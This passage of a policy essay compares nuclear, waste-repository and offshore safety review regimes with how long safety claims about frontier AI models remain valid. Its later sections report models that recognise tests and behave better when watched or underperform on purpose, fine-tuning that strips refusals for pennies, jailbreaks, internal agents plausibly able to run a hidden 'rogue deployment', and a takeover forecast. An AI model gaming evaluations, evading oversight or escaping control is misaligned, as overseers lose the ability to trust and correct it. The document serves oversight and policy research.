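The NRC says in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* that it originally chose 20 years so it could check its understanding of ageing. It now argues that decades of inspections have revealed no fundamental gap that owners could not deal with. That is good evidence about plants in their fifth and sixth decades, but no US commercial reactor has yet run for 60 years, and the NRC warns that new forms of degradation may emerge. Its current guidance on ageing stops at 80 years, so an owner who wanted to run a reactor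 for longer would have to consider what the guidance leaves out.

The package would also let owners apply for renewal at any point in their current term, whereas the present rule makes them wait until the last 20 years. An owner could then get permission to operate a plant until year 80 when it was only ten years old. The NRC thinks experience at similar plants can make up for the plant's own short record, and it would require the owner to update the renewed licence before it took effect.

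An early site permit settles whether a place is suitable for a reactor before anyone applies to build one. Under the package, these permits would no longer expire, but their findings on earthquakes, floods, weather, nearby industry and population would count as settled for only 20 years. After that, anyone who wanted to build would have to update the findings first.

The longer renewals are still a proposal. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gave 31 August as the deadline for comments. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A separate rule, already final, generally sets a 12-month timetable for disputed renewals if the proceedings begin on or after 3 December 2026, according to National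 Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

If renewals were fewer and faster, safety would depend more on inspectors noticing problems between them. The NRC has been losing the people best able to do that. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

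### Ten-yearly reviews in Britain and elsewhere

A British nuclear site licence has no end date, but one of its standard conditions requires the operator to review and reassess its safety cases periodically. *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes three levels of review. Short reviews take place every year or at planned shutdowns, full reviews about every ten years, and exceptional reviews after events such as accidents. France and many other countries also use a ten-year cycle.

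The full review covers ageing, incidents, modifications, changes in standards, hazards such as flooding, and the radiation doses workers have received. It also covers the rest of the plant's life, including dismantling. The operator must also compare the plant with the standards for a new one. Where the plant falls short, the operator must make any reasonably practicable improvement or justify making no change.

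An American renewal does not require such a comparison, because it is meant to preserve the plant's existing safety requirements. The NRC can still impose new requirements at any time, as it did after Fukushima, so American plants do not stay at the standards of the 1970s. But American operators can often wait for the regulator to find gaps, which British operators must look for themselves on a schedule.

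Even a thorough ten-yearly review can go out of date quickly. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ONR had accepted the reviews for Hunterston B in Scotland and Hinkley Point B in Somerset, two plants that started up in 1976 and were expected to close in 2023. The ONR had also accepted a revised safety case for their cores, which consist of thousands of graphite bricks that crack with age. In 2018 inspectors found more cracks in one Hunterston reactor than the operator had predicted, and more than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed off until the ONR accepted a new case in 2020, and both plants closed in 2022. The ten-year review had not predicted how quickly the cracks would spread. The public's protection came from a numerical limit on cracking, regular inspection, and a rule that the reactor could not restart without the regulator's consent.

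### Yucca Mountain

Spent reactor fuel has to stay isolated for far longer than any plant will run. One of its ingredients, neptunium-237, has a half-life of more than two million years. In 1987 Congress picked Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 100 miles north-west of Las Vegas, as the only site the government could study for a permanent repository. The plan was to store up to 70,000 metric tons of waste in metal containers, in tunnels about 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. The containers would eventually corrode, and water would slowly carry radioactive material towards wells in the valley. The greatest danger might therefore come long after the repository closed.

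Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1992 to set a safety standard for the site that was "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In its 1995 report, the Academy found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years or any other fixed date. Some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years, and the local geology was stable enough to allow an assessment over about a million years. The Academy recommended assessing the repository for the time when the risk was greatest, but left it to the EPA to decide how much risk was acceptable.

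The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. Under its 2001 rule, a person living nearby could receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the repository during that period. (The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The agency's main reason was that projections become much less certain further out. It also wanted designers to concentrate on things people can control, such as the containers. The Energy Department still had to calculate and publish the later peak dose, but no limit applied to it. In principle, a repository with containers that lasted 11,000 years could have passed however much radiation escaped afterwards.

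Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year period. The 1992 law required the period to be consistent with the Academy's advice, and the court found that it was not. The judges did not find that 15 millirem was too high, and they rejected the other challenges to the project. Both sides claimed victory. Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* reported that the energy secretary was "pleased", while Nevada's attorney general declared the project "stopped in its tracks".

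The EPA kept its original limit for the first 10,000 years and added a second one for the rest of the million. It took two attempts, which EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) recounts:

| Version | Limit for the first 10,000 years | Limit from then to 1 million years | Result that had to meet the later limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem a year | None | None |
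| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem a year | 350 millirem a year | The median of the simulations |
| 2008 rule | 15 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year | The mean of the simulations |

The change from median to mean matters because a mean takes account of unlikely disasters that a median leaves out. The Energy Department had to simulate many possible futures for the repository, each with different assumptions about corrosion, water and earthquakes. Suppose 99 of 100 simulations gave a dose of 10 millirem and one gave 20,000. The median would be 10, which meets either limit, but the mean would be about 210, which fails the 2008 standard.

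The Energy Department applied for a licence in June 2008, and the NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) made the EPA's new limit part of the licensing rules. The Obama administration then tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped funding it. A court ordered the NRC to resume work with the money it had left. The NRC staff's review, finished in 2015, found that the design met the long-term dose limits but that the department lacked the land and water rights it needed. The commissioners never ruled on the application, so nobody has tested the million-year claim in a full licensing hearing.

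### Three agencies for one repository

A 1982 law divided responsibility for nuclear waste among three agencies. The Energy Department would choose, design and run the repository, the EPA would set the radiation limits, and the NRC would decide whether to license the design. Congress had already split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate promotion from regulation, and the 1982 law also separated setting the radiation limits from licensing.

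The Department of Energy was under pressure to find a site acceptable. It had signed contracts to start taking waste from power companies by 1998 and faced large damages if it did not. If it had also set the standard, it could have chosen one that its preferred site would pass. Setting a radiation limit is partly a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, and the EPA already makes that judgement for other pollutants. Checking a corrosion model requires nuclear engineers, and most of the government's independent nuclear engineers worked for the NRC.

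The arrangement was slow. The EPA took six years to turn the Academy's advice into a rule and another four to replace the part the court struck down, and each time the NRC had to rewrite its rules to match. But it let Nevada challenge the standard separately, before anyone had applied for a licence. If one agency had set the limit and approved the site in a single decision, a mistake about the time period would have been harder to isolate and correct.

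### Precise figures about the distant future

Critics of very long projections say they give false precision. A computer model can calculate a dose for the year 600,000 to several decimal places, though nobody knows whether people will live in Nevada then. The EPA accepted much of this criticism. To see how fast uncertainty grows, it simulated a hypothetical repository with an average dose of 15 millirem at 10,000 years. Between 10,000 years and the time of the peak dose, the gap between the low and high estimates grew about a hundredfold. The International Commission on Radiological Protection has also warned that nobody can forecast doses with any certainty beyond several hundred years.

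Other countries therefore gave less weight to numbers about the distant future. When the EPA surveyed them in 2008, Sweden required a quantitative analysis for the first 1,000 years and a broader look at possible developments after that. France applied a firm dose limit for at least 10,000 years, after which the same limit became only a reference value. Only Switzerland had a numerical standard that could apply for a million years.

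A dose projection can be useful even if it doesn't forecast the actual dose. The calculations for Yucca Mountain showed that the timing and size of the peak dose depended mostly on when the waste containers failed, so designers and reviewers knew to focus on the containers. The EPA also removed some unanswerable questions by telling the Energy Department to assume a person who lives as residents of the nearby Amargosa Valley do today, and to ignore events with less than a one-in-100-million chance of happening each year. The NRC then had to examine the data and assumptions behind the projected dose and decide whether there was a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the limit.

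This reply is persuasive about why regulators should ask for long projections, but it does not settle how strict the limit should be. The EPA estimates that 100 millirem a year carries an annual risk of fatal cancer of about 58 in a million, nearly seven times the risk at 15 millirem. Many commenters on the proposal thought it unfair to allow future generations a higher dose. The EPA answered that models of the distant future cannot reliably distinguish between such small doses, and that 100 millirem is the limit international bodies recommend for the public today. The second answer is better, because a model's inability to distinguish 15 millirem from 100 is a reason to distrust its results and does not support choosing either limit.

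### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), an American repository, combines a very long safety claim with frequent review. It holds plutonium-contaminated tools, clothing, sludge and other material from nuclear weapons work, buried in a salt bed about 2,150 feet under New Mexico. The salt slowly closes around the waste. Under the EPA's general standard for such sites, releases over the whole 10,000-year exposure period must have less than a one-in-ten chance of exceeding a set amount, and less than a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that amount.

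The EPA certified WIPP in 1998, and the first waste arrived in March 1999. Every five years since then, the Energy Department has had to show that the site still complies. If it does not, the EPA can change, suspend or revoke the certification. The division of roles is simpler than at Yucca Mountain because the EPA both sets the standard and judges compliance, but the Energy Department, as the applicant, still has neither role.

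The repeated reviews have added information that nobody had at the start. The most likely way for waste to escape is for someone to drill into it centuries from now while looking for oil or gas. The EPA's rules require the department to estimate how often this will happen from the past 100 years of drilling in the region. Because of the shale boom, that estimate roughly doubled between the first application in 1996 and the one in 2019. The site still passed, but without the later reviews, the outdated 1996 figure would have stood for 10,000 years.

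However, recertification is slow. The EPA has taken from about 20 months to more than three years to review each application, while the site continued to operate. Recertification also doesn't cover every risk. In February 2014 a drum burst underground and released plutonium and americium, because workers at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed it with a cat litter that reacted with the waste. The site stopped taking waste for about three years. The EPA had recertified the site in 2010, but that review covered what would happen after the repository closed. A regulator can spend years on such a review and still miss a packing error, so it needs ordinary inspection as well as long-term assessment.

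### Offshore safety cases

An oil or gas platform changes more often than a nuclear waste repository does. Since the Piper Alpha disaster, British law has required the operator of each offshore installation to write a safety case, which the regulator must accept before the installation can operate. In it, the operator must identify everything that could cause a major accident, show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and describe how it will manage safety day to day. By accepting the safety case, the regulator confirms that it is satisfied with this approach but does not guarantee that the platform is safe. The operator remains responsible for safety.

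The operator must review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator tells it to, and send the regulator a summary. The original 1992 rules required operators to resubmit the entire document every three years, but the government replaced that requirement in 2005, partly to reduce paperwork. Inspectors can also stop work on an installation at any time if they find a serious danger.

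An operator must submit a material change to the regulator without waiting for the next review. Before connecting a new high-pressure well, for example, it must revise the safety case and have the regulator accept the revision. But the operator decides whether a change is material, and it has a reason to decide that it is not. Small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review. The five-year review is partly a safeguard against this, since it makes the operator compare the current platform with the one described in the safety case.

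Neither kind of review ensures that the equipment works. Between 2004 and 2007 inspectors visited nearly 100 British offshore installations and found poorly maintained safety equipment on many of them, even though the regulator had accepted a safety case for every one. Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but the reviews were only one of several changes that followed it.

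### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear waste repository stays in one place, its waste decays at a known rate, and engineers can test how its containers corrode. Graphite and steel usually age over years or decades, so inspectors have time to notice deterioration. By contrast, developers may change a frontier model several times a year, people can copy it if its weights are public, and there is no established theory of how its risks will grow. Review intervals of five or ten years suit things that change slowly, so it would be a mistake to use the same intervals for AI.

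An even bigger difference between nuclear waste and AI is how much the hazard depends on people's behaviour. The Yucca Mountain standard could hold society fixed at its present state because the main hazard, the movement of radioactive material through rock, does not depend much on what people do. The hazard from AI is largely what people do with the model, or what the model does among them, so an assessor who assumed that users would keep behaving as they do now would leave out most of the risk. WIPP is a closer comparison because its main hazard is future drilling, and the estimate for that changed substantially within 25 years.

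The objection about false precision is therefore stronger for AI than for nuclear waste. A ten-year estimate of a model's catastrophic risk may rest on less evidence than a 10,000-year estimate for a salt bed. An assessor could still usefully ask a developer what would have to fail for a model to cause a disaster in ten years' time, and which assumption matters most. The assessor would learn more from that answer than from the probability attached to it.

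The division of roles at Yucca Mountain should work well for AI, because it depends on incentives, not geology. An AI developer with a model to sell has at least as much reason to want a lenient standard as the Energy Department had. The House of Commons committee's plan divides the work similarly.

Hunterston and the offshore rules both support acting when specified events occur, as well as on set dates. The graphite limit worked because the operator and regulator had agreed in advance how much cracking was too much, and because the reactor stayed off while they argued about what to do next. An AI developer and its assessor could likewise agree in advance on a capability level, or a number of safeguard failures, that would suspend an approval. Cracks are easier to count than new capabilities, so a limit for AI would probably need more judgement and a wider safety margin.

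All these industries also keep some ability to reverse a decision. Regulators can shut down a reactor or a platform. American rules require a repository like Yucca Mountain to be designed so that workers could remove the waste for at least 50 years after they start putting it in. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability, and would be asking a regulator to accept an irreversible decision, which nuclear regulators have avoided even for waste they intend to bury permanently.

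## How long a safety claim about a frontier model can last

The weights of a released model stay the same unless someone trains them further, but a safety claim about the model can still become false. People run the weights inside software that keeps improving, attackers study the safeguards, and the developer may give new kinds of users access. To put a time limit on the claim, an assessor needs to know how fast these conditions change and whether anyone would notice.

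### What changes while the weights stay the same

An AI agent is a model plus the software that runs it, known as a scaffold or harness. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, stores notes from earlier steps and lets it use tools such as a web browser. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes methods that improve an agent by changing its scaffold while the model's weights stay fixed. These changes are usually quick and easy to reverse. A safety test measures the weights and scaffold together, so a good result covers only scaffolds no better than the one the testers used.

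*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a model can be improved after its initial training. It expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same benchmark gain. Most of the techniques it surveyed, which included tools, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers, were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because nearly all the techniques date from 2022 and 2023, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes.

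More recently, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had strong AI models write scaffolds for two weaker ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and tested the results on puzzles about what people know and believe. Models that used more reasoning effort wrote better scaffolds, and GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker of the two targets, gained more. On one benchmark the best scaffolds used a shortcut that reduced the questions to fixed rules, but the gains on the others were genuine. An old model can therefore improve when a stronger one comes out, even if its own weights stay the same. The experiments did not cover hacking or biology, so they don't show how large the effect would be on dangerous tasks.

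Users can also run a model with far more computing power than the testers did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a prototype operating system. A test that runs one agent for an hour provides little evidence about what a group of that size could do.

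In its safety framework, Meta promises to test models with the tools and scaffolding that an attacker could find "in the current ecosystem". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework only 25% for how it handles these additions and asked for more detail. Testing with current tools is reasonable for a claim about release day, but it leaves out the tools that people will build later.

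Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, changes the weights of one user's version of a model but not the original. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used ten examples to remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the risk also applies to models whose weights are unpublished. A developer that hosts its model can screen the examples or stop offering the service.

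Attackers may also find a new way round the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 within days of its launch. Organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, and if Anthropic opened it to everyone, any safety claim that relied on vetting users would fail at once.

Changes in the outside world can strengthen or weaken a safety claim. Cheap automated laboratories would make the same biological advice more dangerous, while patching a vulnerability makes code that exploits it useless. The appearance of better models elsewhere strengthens a developer's claim that its model adds little to what attackers can already do, but weakens a claim that the model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, because the better models can write scaffolds for the developer's model.

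### How quickly models are improving

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To measure how fast scores are rising, its researchers fitted straight lines through the models that had the highest score when they came out. Scores rose by 6 points a year across ten models without built-in reasoning, released between March 2023 and February 2025. They rose by 14 points a year across thirteen reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, released between September 2024 and June 2026.

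The analysis used data from 1 September 2026. The trend line, extended to early November, predicted a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, which was at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend line. An assessor who had used the central trend in September to decide how long a safety claim could last would have proved too optimistic within ten weeks.

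An index like this can also overstate progress because it uses tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Planning an attack is probably more like office work than a benchmark question, so the risk may grow more slowly than the score.

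Another measure, used by the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an update to that estimate, reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for the more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

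Both measures rely mostly on released models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used the company's internal data. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces their list of material, which includes scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and about 15 interviews. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

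METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

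Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's conclusion deserves weight but remains a judgement. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, so anyone who watches only public releases will probably notice a speed-up late.

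Suppose a developer's safety claim leaves a margin for one year of improvement at the old pace. That margin lasts about nine months if progress is 1.3 times as fast, six months if it is twice as fast, and four months if it is three times as fast. This is only an illustration, because METR measured how fast new models improve, and nobody has measured how fast better scaffolds improve an old model. But the two rates are connected if new models write the scaffolds, so a developer should express its margin as a gain in ability rather than a number of months.

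### Models that recognise tests

A safety claim can expire only if it was true at the start, and a claim based on tests may be false from the start if the model can tell a test from real use. The model might behave well in tests but not with customers, or it might deliberately do badly when testers measure a dangerous ability.

Evaluators can lose evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no serious misbehaviour in early versions of the model. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, because it did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the same model's potential for sabotage, also raised test recognition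 as a weakness in the evidence.

Models can behave better when they recognise a test, and researchers can partly correct for this by examining and changing a model's internal activity. In 2025 Anthropic identified activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When the researchers suppressed it, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. If they found the right activity, the difference gives an idea of how much ordinary test results overstate how well the model behaves.

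Renewing a safety claim may add little assurance if the assessor repeats the same kind of test. Ten independent reviews, each with an even chance of exposing a false claim, would all miss it less than once in a thousand times. But if the model recognises all ten tests, the reviews may provide little more evidence than one. At renewal, an assessor would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaved with real users.

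### Dates, buffers, triggers and continuous updates

The simplest way to limit a claim is to give it an expiry date, which has the great advantage of working even if nobody has noticed a problem. Buhl and colleagues used two years as an example in 2024. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would advance 28 points in that time. That is more than the gap between o1-mini, which led the index in September 2024, and Fable 5, which led it in June 2026. A shorter period helps, but any date is partly arbitrary, because a new attack may appear the day after a review, and most reviews of a little-used model will find nothing.

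A buffer limits a safety claim by how much changes instead of how much time passes, like the margin in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. For further training, their margin refers to using "over 10%" of the original compute, which makes most sense as a ceiling. Even 10% can allow a lot of training. Their hypothetical model took 10²⁶ operations to train, and a tenth of that is 10²⁵, the EU's systemic-risk threshold for a whole model.

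Several companies once used numerical buffers to decide when to retest a model. In their first frameworks, OpenAI planned to retest whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had doubled, Anthropic when it had quadrupled, and Google DeepMind when it had grown sixfold. Anthropic and DeepMind also planned to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. They needed this second rule because, by Davidson and colleagues' measure, a single good technique could improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, without a large training run. OpenAI and DeepMind later replaced their multiples with more general wording.

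A buffer of any size works only if someone keeps measuring how much of it is left. A developer can do this for a model running on its own computers, but it cannot see how much other people have fine-tuned a copy of published weights.

Event triggers deal better with sudden changes, because an incident, a new jailbreak or a large update can reopen the assessment at once. But someone, usually the developer, has to notice the event, decide that it counts and report it. Small improvements may also add up without any one of them triggering a review, as small modifications can on an oil platform. A rule that mentions only a "substantial modification" may miss a better scaffold written by outsiders.

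*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes updating the safety case continuously, using methods from work on self-driving cars. The proposed system links each claim to indicators that a computer can check. If a safety case says that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the indicator might be the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. When the score passes a limit, the system flags every part of the argument that depends on that score, and staff revise those parts. The paper demonstrates the idea on a safety case template for cyber risks.

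Continuous updating would save much clerical work and make it harder for a developer to leave an outdated claim in place. But the system can track only dangers that someone has thought to measure, so every indicator may look fine while attackers use a new route. If the model recognises the hacking tasks as a test, the system will keep reporting a false claim as true. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be right, particularly for severe risks. Continuous updating also never forces anyone to reconsider the whole case, which is a good reason to keep an expiry date as well.

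### Policy reviews and model reassessments

Most of the review intervals in current law apply to a developer's safety framework, which is its policy for testing and protecting its models. A company can review that policy every year without running any new tests on a model it released two years earlier. Reassessing a model means checking whether the safety claim about it is still true.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the June draft of the Great American AI Act. The table also includes the EU's Code of Practice and three developers' frameworks.

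| Law, bill or framework | How often someone reviews the developer's policy | When someone reassesses models |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least every 12 months | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions; sooner if something undermines the safety argument |
| California | At least once a year | With each new or substantially modified model; summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
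| New York, from January 2027 | At least once a year | With each new or substantially modified model |
| Illinois | At least once a year, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | With each new or substantially modified model |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | At least once a year | Outside assessment of safeguards every six months, and on request after an incident or a substantial modification |
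| FRONTIER Act | Yearly compliance audit | Outside reports at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Yearly, under California law | Risk reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | Yearly, under California law | Before a release, and after a significant change in a model's abilities or in how people can use it |
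| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (2025) | Yearly, under California law | Before a first release, and again if a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |

Six months has become the usual calendar interval for assessing risk, but none of these sources derives it from the pace of change. It happens to match the example above, in which a one-year margin lasts only six months when the pace of progress doubles. If the pace doubled again, the matching interval would be three months.

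The six-monthly assessments in the two federal proposals mainly concern the developer's safeguards as a whole, although the June draft also provided for supplemental reports when unexpected abilities or major changes cast doubt on an earlier finding. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's transparency and audit sections would have lapsed after three years. People may keep using published weights for longer than that.

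State laws mostly impose requirements when a developer does something, such as releasing a model or changing one substantially. A model that its developer leaves alone may never be reassessed, however much its scaffolds improve. The EU's Code handles this better because it requires an update when a model gains abilities through new tools or more computing power, when people start using it in new ways, or when better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. But it exempts a developer from the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A developer could read that as covering any model it has not updated itself. The AI Office should require a new test with the best available scaffold before accepting the exemption.

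METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve published company policies addressed how often to run evaluations. OpenAI's wording is the most useful for deciding when a claim ends, because it treats enabling fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding significant features as possible reasons for a new assessment, even when the underlying model is the same. But it sets no maximum interval between assessments, so it relies on the company to notice each change.

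### A hosted model that the developer can withdraw

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can keep a safety claim valid by fixing the system around the weights, as Anthropic did in June with a new classifier for Fable 5. The developer can also see how people use the model, limit tools and fine-tuning, and switch everything off. A claim that lasts only a few months is therefore tolerable if the developer looks for failures and acts on them.

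A model becomes harder to switch off as more organisations depend on it. If thousands of hospitals and banks build it into their systems, withdrawing it suddenly could itself cause serious harm, and officials will hesitate to order that. An assessor could ask the developer to show that customers can move to an older model at short notice, and to rehearse the move before the safety claim comes up for renewal.

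Safeguards on a hosted model also protect the public only until someone publishes a comparable model without them. Epoch's scores suggest that this period is short. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with public weights in January 2026, scored 148. This put it between the leading models of June and August 2025, a gap of about six months. Dangerous abilities may spread faster or more slowly than the general abilities the index measures. Still, once a developer has a very capable hosted model, others have limited time to repair software or improve checks on DNA orders before similar abilities are available to anyone.

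### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control its scaffold, fine-tuning or users. The safety case cannot rely on monitoring or classifiers, because anyone can run the model without them. The developer has to argue that, for as long as people keep copies, the model could not do serious harm even if someone were determined to make it dangerous.

OpenAI tried to make such an argument in August 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold. It added at most a little to the biological capabilities of models whose weights were already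 public.

This is much better evidence than an ordinary test, because it includes something that attackers would do. But its two claims age differently. The comparison with other published models became easier to defend over time, because within three months another published model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had reached 146 on Epoch's index, where gpt-oss-120b scores 141. The claim about the model's absolute abilities became weaker, because OpenAI's researchers could use only the training methods and scaffolds of 2025.

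A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text relevant to biological threats. Their models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A scaffold with a good search tool might therefore restore much of what the developer removed, so filtering should stay effective longest for information that is hard to find elsewhere.

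A developer could use its strongest unreleased model to write scaffolds for the model whose weights it plans to publish. This would preview what outsiders may be able to do several months later, when models as strong as the unreleased one are on sale. The developer could also host the model for six months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. Neither step extends the evidence by more than a year or so, while people may use copies of the weights for ten years. Once the period covered by the evidence ends, the developer is relying on the model being obsolete and on defences having improved faster than the ways of misusing it.

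### A model that helps build its successor

A model that a company uses for its own research and never releases may still be hard to control, even though its few users are all staff. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

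Anthropic's recent risk reports show how quickly claims about internal models go out of date. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and imprecise questions. In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

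METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, because of what it expected from future models.

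METR's review was careful and drew on unusually good access, but it described models the company had already surpassed. A report every six months would have the same weakness. For internal models, a change of role is a better trigger for a new safety claim. The developer would make the claim before letting a model write training code, choose training data or judge another model's behaviour, and the claim would end when a more capable model took over the work.

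Withdrawing an internal model may also fail to remove its influence. By the time someone finds a flaw in it, the model may have written part of its successor's code or graded the successor's answers during training. To undo that influence, the company might have to discard the successor as well. An assessor could at least require a record of what each model contributed to the next, so that when a safety claim fails, the company knows which later claims depended on it.

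## How uncertainty about long-term risk affects both choices

An insurer cannot tell which of its customers will die next year, but it can use its records to estimate how many will. An assessor judging a frontier model over ten years has no such records, and experts disagree about how the danger would arise and how likely it is. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, reserving the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*. Policy analysts now speak of deep uncertainty when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how much each outcome matters.

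A regulator can check a measurable risk against a limit, such as one chance in 1,000 per decade. Under deep uncertainty, two competent assessors could reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100 from the same test results. More tests of the model might not narrow the gap if they disagree about how fast AI research will speed up, or whether governments could stop a rogue system.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

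On 9 November Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings and was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including the US president, can stop them.

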